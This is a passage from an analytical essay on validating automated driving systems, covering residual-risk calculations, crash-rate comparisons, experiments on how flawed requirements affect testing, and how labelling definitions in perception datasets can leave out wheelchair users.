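- Several behaviours can cause the same harm. If the team also allows one injury per 100 million miles for late braking and another for swerving, the total is three times what it meant to accept.
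- The probabilities depend on the system. If the robotaxi works in dense traffic and has a car close behind it 30% of the time, needless braking is three times as dangerous as the team calculated.

They propose adding up the risk over every combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

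In their example, plates of ice slide off the roof of a lorry ahead. The car may be following too closely because it cannot see the load well, which is a performance insufficiency. Or it may make an evasive manoeuvre that its designers specified badly, which is an insufficiency of specification. The ice can hit the car in either case, so both insufficiencies belong in the sum. The car's choice of route partly determines how often it is behind a lorry.

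The corrected formula is much better, but it brings back the problem of the open road because it sums only over known combinations. Putze and colleagues say they assume that the harm has no other causes. If nobody on the team has thought of ice on lorries, the calculation omits its share of the risk, which a simple count of injuries would include. So a team can have evidence that takes hundreds of millions of miles to collect, or quicker evidence that is only as complete as its list of hazards. The quicker evidence depends on the quality of the requirements and the analysis behind them, as the first position predicts.

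### Ways to drive less

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, assess ten ways to reduce the distance, including the one above. They describe their ratings as subjective, and their running example is automatic emergency braking, which is much simpler than a robotaxi.

The easiest way to reduce the driving required is to accept a lower confidence level. The standard does not set one, and its example uses 67%. By Betschinske and colleagues' formula, raising that to 99% makes the distance about 4.2 times as long (they give 4.6, which would be right for a starting level of 63%). Lowering the confidence level saves a lot of driving but increases the chance of approving a system that is too dangerous, and they do not recommend it without a good justification.

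A more useful method splits the rate of the hazardous behaviour into two factors. The rate at which a car fails to brake for an obstacle equals the rate at which it meets obstacles multiplied by the probability that it fails to brake when it meets one. A team can measure the first on ordinary roads and the second with many obstacles on a test track. If it has 97.5% confidence in each result, it has at least 95% confidence in the combined result. But somebody has to choose test obstacles that resemble those on the road.

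*Extreme value analysis* uses near misses. Engineers record how close the car comes to a collision on every trip, fit a statistical curve to the closest cases, and use the curve to estimate how often the distance would reach zero. Åsljung and colleagues obtained collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics from far less driving than the standard test needs, but the estimates depended heavily on how they measured closeness. The method suits hazards that produce near misses of varying closeness, but a car that has not detected a pedestrian may show no sign of trouble until it hits one.

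Teams can also replay old sensor recordings through new software, choose especially difficult routes, or use scenarios in a simulator. Each method needs a further argument that its results apply to ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that every method has gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They also explain that a team may not extend a test that has gone badly. If the team planned for no failures and has one, continuing until the numbers look acceptable gives a dangerous system extra chances to pass by luck.

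### Choosing the threshold

An injury rate alone can't show whether a car is safe enough, because somebody has to choose the acceptance criterion. That criterion is itself a requirement, and it can be a bad one. ISO 21448 lists several principles for choosing it. One is a *positive risk balance*, which requires the system to reduce harm overall, usually compared with human drivers. Another requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A fleet could meet the first and fail the second if the company running it knew of a cheap repair that would prevent half of the remaining crashes but didn't make it.

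The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. Crash statistics include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, whereas British law and the UN rules refer to a careful and competent driver. Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and cause half of the crashes. Everyone else then has a crash rate 44% below the average. A company whose fleet has a crash rate 20% below the average could truthfully advertise it as safer than humans, but the fleet would still crash much more often per mile than these other drivers.

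Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulated conflicts. It cannot turn the model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare a fleet with either such drivers or human drivers in general, but add that having a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe".

Supporters of validating by results can reply that one public threshold is easier to examine than thousands of requirements in a company's files. A layperson can have an opinion on whether a robotaxi should injure fewer people than an average driver or a sober one, but few laypeople could judge whether a required detection range is adequate. The threshold may still be wrong, but people would probably notice the error before long, and the choice of threshold doesn't change how many injuries occurred.

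### Who is behind the average

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes an imaginary fleet that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians died each year before, the new figures might be 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians. The fleet would save 50 lives a year overall, but many people would reject an arrangement that makes vehicle occupants safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

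The obvious answer is to report a separate rate for each group, and so far those rates favour Waymo. It reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. Its smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is 48%, for rear-end crashes.

Dividing the data leaves fewer crashes in each group, though. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes between driverless Waymo cars and cyclists. The rate was 1.19 times the human one, but the 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars might have been much safer for cyclists or several times as dangerous. Waymo's more recent data covers about five times as many miles and has 9 injury crashes against an expected 65, which makes the second possibility look unlikely.

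Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. A table that divides victims into pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists cannot show whether a neighbourhood bears more than its share of the harm. Leaving out neighbourhoods is the same sort of omission as leaving cyclists out of the stated needs, but it is easier to correct because analysts can re-sort the crash records by neighbourhood.

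### New software and old miles

Waymo's figures combine all its driverless miles, across many software versions and several hardware generations. A new version could be worse than the last, and Betschinske and colleagues note that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour enough that earlier evidence no longer represents it.

Waymo replies that researchers have long combined data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as emergency braking. Its fleet has also grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are fair if the question is whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but they help less in validating a version that is about to be released.

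How quickly results would reveal a bad update depends on the kind of harm it causes. At its recent pace, the fleet drives about 15 million miles in four weeks and would normally have about 10 injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled the injury rate, there would be about 21, and the company would have good reason to suspect a problem, but only after about ten extra injury crashes. An update that doubled only the risk of death could go unnoticed for many months, and by then another update would probably have replaced it.

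Before the first launch, there are no results from driverless operation. Even Waymo, which has the best road record, decides whether to release a version on the basis of a safety case, with written acceptance criteria for many separate hazards. It describes its crash data as retrospective validation, which checks afterwards whether those criteria were good enough. A long run of low injury rates is decent evidence that they were. It also gives some reason to trust the same process with the next version, though not as much as miles driven by that version would.

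### Harm and lawbreaking without a crash

Crash rates leave out some harm because of how researchers define a crash. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. This is fair to both sides, because police records of human crashes do not count untouched vehicles either. But suppose the robotaxi from the first example stops in the cycle lane, and a cyclist swerves round it and is hit by a van. The comparison would exclude that crash, although the robotaxi helped to cause it and the company might have to report it to NHTSA.

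Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, collected incidents in which robotaxis caused trouble without hitting anything. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Cars drove into closed streets, dragged emergency tape and downed power lines along the road, or stopped in groups and blocked traffic. Some had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. Stopping may lower the car's risk of a collision while raising the risk to somebody waiting for an ambulance.

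Other behaviour is illegal but usually harmless. Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses without hitting a child. Designers programmed one driver assistance system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and the manufacturer had to recall it. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and make the roads safer overall. They think people would still regard the risk as unreasonable, because the company would have automated a violation of the law.

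They therefore propose to define safety as meeting a set of constraints instead of minimising risk. A *safety constraint* is a limit on risk, or on some other aspect of the system, based on stakeholders' requirements. Low overall risk would normally be one constraint. Others might limit the risk to pedestrians, or require the car to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches, regardless of the collision risk its software calculates. Losses would include property damage and harm to society as well as injury.

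Koopman and Widen propose definitions and illustrate them with incidents, so their paper does not show how much harm crash rates miss. The most debatable part is the rolling stop. If the hypothetical study were right, enforcing the constraint would lead to more injuries, and someone who cares only about results would say the law should change. Koopman and Widen's answer is stronger for the fire engines, where the constraint protects people whose injuries never enter the crash statistics.

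Their definition also makes validation depend on requirements again, because a team can check only the constraints that somebody has written down. Koopman and Widen accept that gaps are inevitable and that some constraints will come from future court cases. Once a company decided what counts as blocking a fire engine or illegally passing a school bus, it could count those events per million miles as easily as it counts crashes. Complaints depend less on such decisions. San Francisco's firefighters could tell that a robotaxi was in their way without a definition from the companies, and their reports identified a need that the companies could then write down.

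## Whether flawed requirements lead to worse tests and designs: the experiments

Crash counts and complaints reveal a need missing from the requirements only once the cars are on the road. Before that, engineers and testers work largely from written requirements, so it matters how much harm a flawed one does. If testers usually noticed wrong requirements and corrected for them, requirements would limit testing much less than the first position implies. Rewriting awkwardly worded requirements would be a waste of time if the wording did no harm.

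Researchers have tested whether flawed requirements lead to worse tests and worse designs, mostly with ordinary business software. It helps to distinguish flaws of content, where a requirement describes the wrong behaviour, from flaws of form, where it describes the right behaviour in a way that people may misread.

### Wrong statements and negative statements

In *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* (2017), Mund, Femmer and colleagues asked 41 students at the Technical University of Munich to write system tests from a real company's specification. The students had 45 minutes for three use cases (descriptions of how somebody uses the system) and could not ask questions. The researchers divided them randomly into four groups and gave two groups a version of the first use case with two wrong statements.

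The obvious error was that the flawed text required an error message when the data was complete and valid, instead of having the system import it. The subtle error was that the text had an algorithm check the records, instead of having an employee approve each one by hand.

| Text that the students received | Noticed the error | Wrote a test of the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | – | 100% |
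| Obvious error | 80% | 47% |
| Subtle error | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for the obvious error are consistent with 7 correct tests out of 15. With so small a sample, the true share of correct tests could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%, but even 70% is well below the 100% that students achieved with the correct text. If the figure for the subtle error also comes from about 15 tests, the true share for that error could be as high as 18%.

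Some students noticed the obvious error but still did not write a correct test, perhaps because they had no way to find out what the company wanted. One wrote that she would have liked to ask the customer. In a real project she could have, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from obvious errors. Being able to ask would have helped little with the subtle error, because nobody noticed it.

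The subtle error resembles the ten-second wait at the school bus, because each statement makes sense by itself and a tester can turn it directly into a test. The result is good evidence for the first position, at least for testers who have only the document to work from.

Mund and colleagues also examined whether knowledge of the business makes up for a bad document. Just before the task, two of the groups heard a talk about the company's processes that included the intended behaviour for both errors. The talk made little difference: half of the briefed students corrected the obvious error, compared with 44% of the others, and nobody corrected the subtle one. But judging by the percentages, only about six briefed students worked on the flawed text, so the true rate at which briefed students correct the subtle error could still be almost 40%. The researchers also point out that a short talk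 cannot replace years of experience. An experienced school-bus driver might do much better than these students, but a team should not count on one briefing to protect its tests from a wrong requirement.

To test the flaw of form, the researchers reworded five positive requirements as negative ones. For example, a requirement that the user enter at least one character became a ban on entering zero characters. The rewording did not lead students to test the wrong behaviour, as 93% of their tests of the negative statements were correct, against 90% for the positive ones. However, they left 51% of the negative statements untested, compared with 38% of the positive ones. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 15% of the time if negative wording had no effect).

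The rewriting also changed the content of at least one requirement. In the positive version, users who nominated themselves as their substitute received an error message. The negative version only prohibited this, which gave testers less to check. The share of students who wrote no test for this requirement rose from 8% to 35%, one of the two largest increases among the five. The experiment therefore does not establish whether negative wording makes testers skip requirements, but it suggests that wrong content does far more damage than negative wording.

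### Ten years of research on the passive voice

INCOSE, like many textbooks, advises engineers to write requirements in the active voice, because a passive sentence can leave out who performs the action. "The doors shall be unlocked after a collision", for instance, does not specify whether the ADS, a passenger or a remote operator unlocks them.

In *On The Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modelling*, Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò (2014) gave 15 students seven one-sentence requirements, two of them about a car's instruments. Eight students received passive versions and seven received active ones. For each requirement, the students drew a domain model, a diagram of the people and things involved and the links between them.

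On average, readers of the passive sentences missed 7.9 links in total, and readers of the active ones missed 4.1 (p = 0.02). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.75. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random reader from the passive group missed more links than a random reader from the active group, minus the probability of the reverse. It would be 0 if the groups did equally well and 1 if everyone in the passive group missed more links than everyone in the active group. The passive group also missed slightly more people and things, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

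One of the car sentences had a larger effect. Its passive version mentioned "which turn signal is set", while the active version named the driver who sets it. Students with the passive version failed to identify the driver as the main actor. They failed because the sentence left out the driver, which the passive voice makes easier to do. A passive sentence can also name the driver, as in "the turn signal is set by the driver".

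Krisch and Houdek had experts in the car industry judge whether real requirements were problematic, according to *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024). The experts found most of the passive requirements unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied the missing information. This is useful evidence from the right industry, but it concerns the experts' opinions, not the designs or tests that people produced from the requirements, and the students' work on the subtle error shows that people can be content with a sentence that misleads them.

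Frattini and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the students' diagrams. Femmer and colleagues had compared the two groups by how many links each student missed. The groups had only seven and eight students, so a few who were bad at drawing diagrams could make a large difference. Three students in the passive group could not draw links at all, although they identified the people and things quite well. They may have struggled with the passive voice or with the task itself.

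The reanalysis used all 105 diagrams separately and changed two things:

- **The assumed causes of a missing link.** The new model allowed for each student's skill and experience and for the difficulty of each sentence. It also allowed for the fact that somebody who leaves the driver out of a diagram cannot draw a link to the driver.
- **The statistical method.** Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible sizes for each effect and updates it with the data. It gives a probability for each possible size, where the original test gave only a verdict on whether the difference was statistically significant.

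Passive voice still seemed to do some harm, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no harm. Frattini and colleagues presented this mainly as a lesson about statistical methods. In *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses*, Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues (2024) later made the changes one at a time and found that the new assumptions were mostly responsible. The table shows how often each version of the analysis predicts that a passive sentence leads to more, fewer or the same number of missing links compared with an active one.

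| Analysis of the same 105 diagrams | More missing links | No difference | Fewer missing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian method, original assumptions | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Bayesian method, new assumptions (the published reanalysis) | 34% | 49% | 17% |
| Bayesian method, without the measures of experience | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The last version fits best, because the measures of experience were crude and added little. The effect was again statistically significant in a conventional analysis with the same assumptions. Passive voice therefore probably does some harm in this task, though much less reliably than the original totals suggested.

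Adjusting for missing people and things could hide real harm from passive sentences. If a passive sentence makes a student overlook the driver, the student also misses the driver's link to the turn signal, but the adjusted analysis would not count that missing link as an effect of the passive. In these data, that adjustment alone barely changed the estimate.

### Pronouns that point to the wrong thing

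A newer experiment, reported in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024), compared passive voice with ambiguous pronouns. Six students and 19 practitioners from six companies each drew diagrams for four sentences adapted from the specification of a data-processing facility for the Mars Express spacecraft. One sentence had no flaw, one was passive, one had an ambiguous pronoun and one had both flaws. Because everyone worked on all four, the researchers could compare diagrams drawn by the same person, which reduced the effect of differences in skill.

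Passive voice again had only a minor effect. According to the researchers' later summary, it led to more missing links in about 45% of cases and fewer in 25%. Ambiguous pronouns had a strong effect and, in particular, led people to connect the wrong things.

For example, an ADS requirement might read, "When an ambulance approaches a cyclist, the ADS shall keep clear of it." A tester who thinks "it" means the ambulance may never measure the gap to the cyclist. The author correctly intended the ADS to keep clear of the cyclist, but the ambiguous wording could lead to a test of something else.

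Each kind of flaw appeared on its own in only one sentence, so if that sentence was hard for some other reason, its flaw would look harmful. The careful statistics cannot correct for this. An experiment by Kamsties and colleagues, which Frattini and colleagues cite, makes the result more credible. In it, students misread between 20% and 37% of ambiguous pronouns when they translated requirements into a more formal notation. But Frattini and colleagues also cite two studies that found ambiguity in general to have a negligible effect on later work. A likely reason for the difference is that people in real projects can ask one another what a sentence means.

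### When a property of a requirement is a defect

Results like these fit an *activity-based view* of requirement quality, which Femmer, Mund and Méndez Fernández proposed in 2015. On this view, a property of a requirement is a defect only if it harms an activity that uses the requirement, such as designing, programming or testing. For example, the passive voice is not a defect in a sentence that everyone understands, even though it breaks a writing rule.

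The same property of a specification can help one activity and harm another. For example, pictures of the planned screens make a specification easier to understand but harder to maintain. *Measuring the Fitness-for-Purpose of Requirements* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2024) begins to list what researchers would have to measure. Its first model contains 24 activities and 16 attributes, such as how long an activity takes and how correct and complete its results are.

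The view gives a team a reason to spend time on the flaws that cause problems, but there is little evidence about which ones do. In an earlier survey of 57 studies that proposed criteria for good requirements, Frattini and colleagues found that only 40 discussed consequences and only 11 offered empirical evidence of them.

A company could also misuse the view by measuring only convenient activities. The ten-second wait is quick to program and easy to test, so a company that measured only programming and verification would rate it highly. It counts as a defect once the company also measures what happens when children cross the road.

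### Missing requirements at Ericsson and wrong ones in spacecraft

Frattini (2024), in *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality*, applied the activity-based view at the telecommunications company Ericsson. Frattini interviewed eight engineers who turn requirements into solutions, and analysed 100 reports of problems that the company's experts had attributed to the requirements stage, though some proved to have other causes.

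Of the 79 remaining problems in the published table, 53 came from missing requirements. Most of these led to incorrect or incomplete software. Inconsistent requirements caused 11 problems, ambiguous ones 8 and incorrect ones 4.

These numbers suggest that a team that only polishes the wording of its requirements is neglecting the larger risk of missing requirements, which wording rules can't address. They do not show what share of Ericsson's software problems came from requirements, because Frattini selected only reports that the company had already attributed to requirements. They may also undercount incorrect requirements, because if the software and the test both follow a wrong requirement, the test passes and there may be no report. Missing requirements may be overcounted, because after almost any failure somebody can think of a requirement that would have prevented it.

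In the interviews, engineers reported that requirements which prescribe a solution can cause misunderstandings and leave gaps in the tests, but also make the work easier to estimate and plan. Engineers who had helped write a requirement had less trouble understanding it. That is a reason for an ADS company to involve its testers early, though people who helped write a wrong requirement may find it harder to doubt.

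Older evidence on errors of content comes from spacecraft software. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work correctly, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacts with the rest of the system.

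This supports the first position's concern about wrong requirements but counts against a strong version of that position. Engineers found these errors during testing, so testing can expose a faulty requirement, at least when the software has to work with real hardware and somebody recognises the wrong behaviour. Lutz's sample could not include errors that testing missed, so it does not show how many there were.

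### Links between requirements and code

Poor requirements may also make it harder to work out which code implements them. Engineers need to know this when a requirement changes. If the robotaxi team replaces the ten-second wait, for example, it has to find all the code that uses that wait. When links between requirements and code are missing, software can recover them by comparing the text of the requirements with the code.

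In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (June 2026) studied how well five such tools work on flawed text. Their data were 189 use cases from a tourism project and a healthcare project, for which people had already recorded the correct links. They identified 28 possible flaws, of which 16 varied enough in the data to be analysed.

They report that 13 of the 16 properties had at least a weak effect, but chance alone could produce that many. An effect counted as weak if a 50% interval around the estimate excluded zero for at least one of four measures of performance. Even if none of the properties had any effect, roughly 8 to 15 would pass this test, depending on how strongly the four measures are correlated.

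In the stronger results, long sentences, negative statements and pronouns that refer back to earlier text all made the tools suggest more wrong links. Implementation details, which most guides tell authors to leave out, seemed to help slightly, presumably because the requirement then shares more words with the code. This fits the activity-based view, since a detail that ties designers to a poor solution can still help somebody find the code later.

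Use cases with many links to the code also scored better, with up to about 20 percentage points more of the suggested links being correct. This is partly because one of the tools always retrieves 20 candidates, and more of them will be correct if more correct links exist.

The study covers only two projects, and its most advanced tool used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Models available in late 2026 might handle long sentences and pronouns much better.

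### From classroom tasks to automated driving

Experienced ADS testers would probably notice more errors than the students did. Mund and colleagues describe their students' tests as rather poor overall. Testers at an ADS company also have reviews, colleagues to ask and much more than 45 minutes. These differences suggest that the experiments overstate the harm. But a company has thousands of interdependent requirements that change over time, and a reviewer is more likely to miss a subtle error among them than in three use cases.

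The harm also depends on how much people rely on the specification. Mund and colleagues surveyed practitioners at a large multinational company. Of 31 who needed to know the requirements for their work, 74% had used the specification, 94% had used meetings and 87% had used personal conversations. Those who had not helped to write the requirements relied on the specification more. People also tended to rank it higher as a source when safety or security was important to the project. Flaws in the specification may therefore matter more for an ADS than for an office program, although the link with safety was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

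A greater difficulty is that none of these experiments measured validation. The researchers judged tests and diagrams against their own correct answers, and nobody used a finished system. The experiments can therefore shed light on the gap between the requirements and the stated needs, but not on any gap between the stated needs and what people really need, because the researchers' answers stand in for both. For example, Mund and colleagues could tell that a student had failed to test for approval by an employee, but not whether that approval was useful to anyone.

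A better experiment would start from one set of stated needs for a robotaxi and three versions of the requirements. The first version would be sound, the second would have the same content but be poorly worded, and the third would be well worded but have some wrong or missing content. Researchers would randomly assign professional test engineers to the versions. Each engineer would write verification tests from the requirements and plan validation trials from the stated needs.

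The researchers would then add several known faults to one ADS, such as moving off from a school bus while children are still crossing, and run every engineer's tests and trials on it in a simulator. They would count how many faults each engineer's tests and trials exposed. To cover the second gap, a separate group would interview cyclists, parents and firefighters, then add faults that violate only needs missing from the stated list.

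Such a study would be larger than any described here, but not impossibly large. If 80% of engineers with sound requirements caught a particular fault and 50% of those with flawed ones did, a study with about 40 engineers per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The validation trials would be the most interesting part because they would show whether engineers who have read a flawed requirement also plan trials that miss the flaw, as could happen with the fifty-metre rule.

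## How a requirement flaw passes into the data and tests of learned components

Many parts of an ADS are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, engineers collect street images, pay people to draw boxes around the pedestrians, and train a model until its boxes closely match the hand-drawn ones. A human tester may notice that a requirement is wrong, as some of the Munich students did. Training has no such safeguard, so the detector learns mistakes in the labelling rules. If the same rules produce the test labels, the test contains the same mistakes.

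### From "person" to "pedestrian" to a score of 99%

Suppose the robotaxi team starts with a sound driving requirement that the car must not hit anybody in the road. Wheelchair users are then left out through a series of small steps.

| Step | What the team writes or does |
|---|---|
| Driving behaviour | The ADS shall not hit a person in the road |
| Perception requirement | The detector shall find at least 98% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
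| Data requirement | Collect street images with pedestrians, by day and night, in dry weather and rain |
| Labelling instructions | Draw a box around every pedestrian, meaning a person who is walking, running or standing |
| Training labels | Annotators draw no boxes around wheelchair users |
| Test labels | Annotators follow the same instructions and leave them out again |
| Reported score | The detector finds 99.0% of pedestrians and passes |

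The flaw is a mismatch between the requirements and the stated needs, since the original wording covered everyone. Each change of wording looks like a harmless clarification, and the last one follows INCOSE's advice by replacing a loose term with a definition that annotators can apply.

Leaving wheelchair users unlabeled does more harm than leaving them out of the images. During training, software compares the detector's boxes with the annotators' boxes and adjusts the detector to reduce the differences. A person without a box counts as background, like a lamp post. When the detector correctly finds an unlabeled wheelchair user, training therefore treats the detection as an error and makes similar detections less likely.

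Now suppose the test images show 1,000 people, including 15 wheelchair users. *Recall* is the share of people present that the detector finds.

| Group | People in the images | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with labels | 985 | 975 | 99.0% |
| Wheelchair users, without labels | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 978 | 97.8% |

The team sees only the first row. With complete labels, it would see 97.8%, and the detector would narrowly fail its 98% requirement. Even with that figure, the team could easily overlook that the detector misses four out of five wheelchair users, so it also needs to measure recall for them separately. Adding more test images labeled the same way would not help, just as the team learned nothing about the rest of the street from more crosswalk tests.

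A team that chose between two detectors by their test scores could even pick the worse one. *Precision* is the share of a detector's finds that are correct according to the labels. The three wheelchair users the detector found have no labels, so they may count as false alarms. If they do, and there are no other false alarms, its precision is 975 out of 978, or 99.7%. A better detector that found all 15 wheelchair users would have the same reported recall but a precision of only 975 out of 990, or 98.5%.

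If the flaw affected only the training labels, complete test labels would expose it. The team could therefore give some of the test images to people who have never seen the labelling instructions, and ask them to mark everyone the car must not hit. If the images show a random sample of 200 people, there is a 95% chance that at least one uses a wheelchair. This check takes little effort, but it works only because the people marking the images apply the original driving requirement.

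### Who counts as a pedestrian in public datasets

Public datasets contain similar decisions. *nuScenes* (2020) introduced a widely used collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, in which annotators sorted objects into 23 classes. For the official detection contest, its creators merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels, leaving 10 classes. They merged some classes of people into "pedestrian" and marked others "void", which excludes them from the contest. The label counts come from a summary sheet, *data card nuScenes*.

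| Original class | Labels | Class in the detection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Void |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Void |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | Void |

The contest counts police officers as pedestrians but leaves out strollers, which have more labels, so rarity alone did not decide the choice. Somebody judged that a police officer is similar enough to other pedestrians but a wheelchair user is not. That is understandable in a research contest, where a mixed class makes results harder to interpret. But if a company copied the contest's classes, its detector's score would not cover wheelchair users.

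The original labels exist, so anyone can restore these people to the data. Measuring recall for them would still be difficult because annotators labelled each object every half second, so the 503 labels may represent only a few dozen people.

The labels can also be incomplete. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an outside company, Scale AI, labelled the nuScenes dataset and ran several rounds of quality checks, but did not document the checks. The dataset's team then made videos of the labelled scenes and found several objects without labels. The team also deleted every box that contained no laser or radar points, because the object was probably hidden or far away. Missing such an object does not lower a detector's score, although a hidden child may matter a great deal to a careful driver.

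The Argoverse dataset's *3D Object Detection* defines a pedestrian more broadly, as any person who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle, including people who are sitting or lying down. Somebody who falls in the road therefore still counts as a pedestrian, whereas labels based on the invented team's definition would omit that person from the moment of falling.

### Where companies lose the meaning

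Engineers who build these systems recognise the problem. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies. The interviews were arranged through contacts in the Swedish car industry and took place in late 2021 and early 2022. Seventeen of the 19 people discussed how to break requirements down into smaller ones.

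One engineer could roughly work out how accurate the perception system had to be for a driving function, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the software works. The developers had to make that further translation, and with so many translations "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Others reported that customers sometimes send clear, precise labelling requirements that nobody could meet with the images supplied.

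Another participant wondered whether recognising 99% of the boxes was enough. In the wheelchair example, that depends on which people are in the 1% that go unrecognised and which people were never labelled with a box.

*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) used the same interviews to study data and labels. One engineer described hundreds of annotators interpreting a specification differently, so that the same type of object was given one class in one image and another in the next. The engineer considered this a bigger problem than bounding boxes that were a few pixels off. At a workshop with 25 people from industry, consistency received the most votes of any labelling problem and pixel precision received none. The lead was small, since the percentages imply five of 31 votes for consistency and four for correctness.

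Consistent labels can still be wrong, and consistency can make a flaw harder to find. If the labeling instructions exclude wheelchair users and every annotator follows them, the test will not show any case where the detector misses a wheelchair user. It would show some of these misses if a third of the annotators ignored the instructions and drew boxes around wheelchair users anyway.

Requirements can also fall out of date after a good start. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025. By *requirements debt* they mean incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team leaves uncorrected, at the price of more work later. They describe several ways in which it builds up:

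- *Semantic drift*: engineers retrain a model, and the documents no longer describe what it does.
- *Validation backlog*: software updates arrive faster than the team can check them.
- Implicit requirements: a new ability, such as predicting where someone will walk, brings expectations about accuracy and timing that nobody writes down.

Drift can be harmful even when the system has improved. Suppose an engineer notices the missing wheelchair users, adds labels for them and retrains the detector, but leaves the old definition of "pedestrian" in the requirements. The car is now safer, but a year later the company sends those requirements to a new labelling supplier, who follows the old definition and leaves wheelchair users out again.

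The interviews are stronger evidence that perception requirements keep changing than that the changes cause harm. Most of the published quotations describe new sensors, software or regulations, and Saeeda and Abraham infer much of the debt from them. Neither group of researchers measured how often a lost requirement led a system to miss a person. The difficulty extends beyond these companies. In *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) reviewed 126 studies and found that specifying requirements was among the most common challenges for AI systems in general.

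### Better instructions for annotators

One remedy is to treat labelling instructions as requirements. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes two documents for this.

The first document is a card that the carmaker, its suppliers and the labelling company fill in together before labelling begins. It records what the system is for, where it will operate and which people the images must include. It also covers legal limits, classes and tools, quality checks, and who may change the rules. The second document contains the rules, which follow a fixed pattern stating what must appear, in what context, what the annotator shall then do, and any constraints. Each rule also has a reason, an acceptance test and a link back to the card.

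In one example, a car has to brake for people in crowded cities. At least 10% of the road users in the images must be wheelchair users, at least 15% e-scooter riders and at least 5% children. Annotators must label a wheelchair user as a "rider" and add a "wheelchair" label, because wheelchair users usually move more slowly than other riders and the software predicts their paths differently. They must also ignore a person's reflection in a shop window, because the car might otherwise brake for it.

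The quotas make omissions much easier to notice. Under the card, the customer can reject a batch unless its labels cover more than 99% of road users. If only one road user in 200 were in a wheelchair, a labelling company could leave out every wheelchair user and still reach 99.5%. With the 10% quota, the same omission would limit it to at most 90%.

But a quota covers only groups that somebody has named. The card defines a pedestrian as a live person on foot who is walking, running or standing, and a rider as a person on a small vehicle such as a bicycle or e-scooter. Somebody lying in the road after a fall fits neither definition. An annotator might flag the image as ambiguous, which the card encourages, or might apply the definitions and give the person neither label.

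Peng and colleagues checked the method against a list of 18 kinds of labelling error and their 44 root causes from earlier research in the car industry. By their own analysis, the card addresses 29 of the causes and the rules address 18, with some overlap. Neither prevents tired annotators from making mistakes. The researchers have not yet measured whether annotators make fewer errors when they use the documents.

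They also expect software to do more of the labelling while people check its work. That should make the labels more consistent, but software that applied the faulty definition of "pedestrian" would leave out wheelchair users more consistently than people would.

### If a person can see it

A team can use human vision as the standard instead of trying to list every difficult condition. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a change to an image which does not affect a person's decision should not affect the component's either. Frost on a lens, for example, may make a car look different without making it hard to recognise.

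They first need to measure how much an image has changed. Their measure, Δv, uses an established score called VIF, which estimates how much visual information an altered image keeps:

Δv = 1 − VIF

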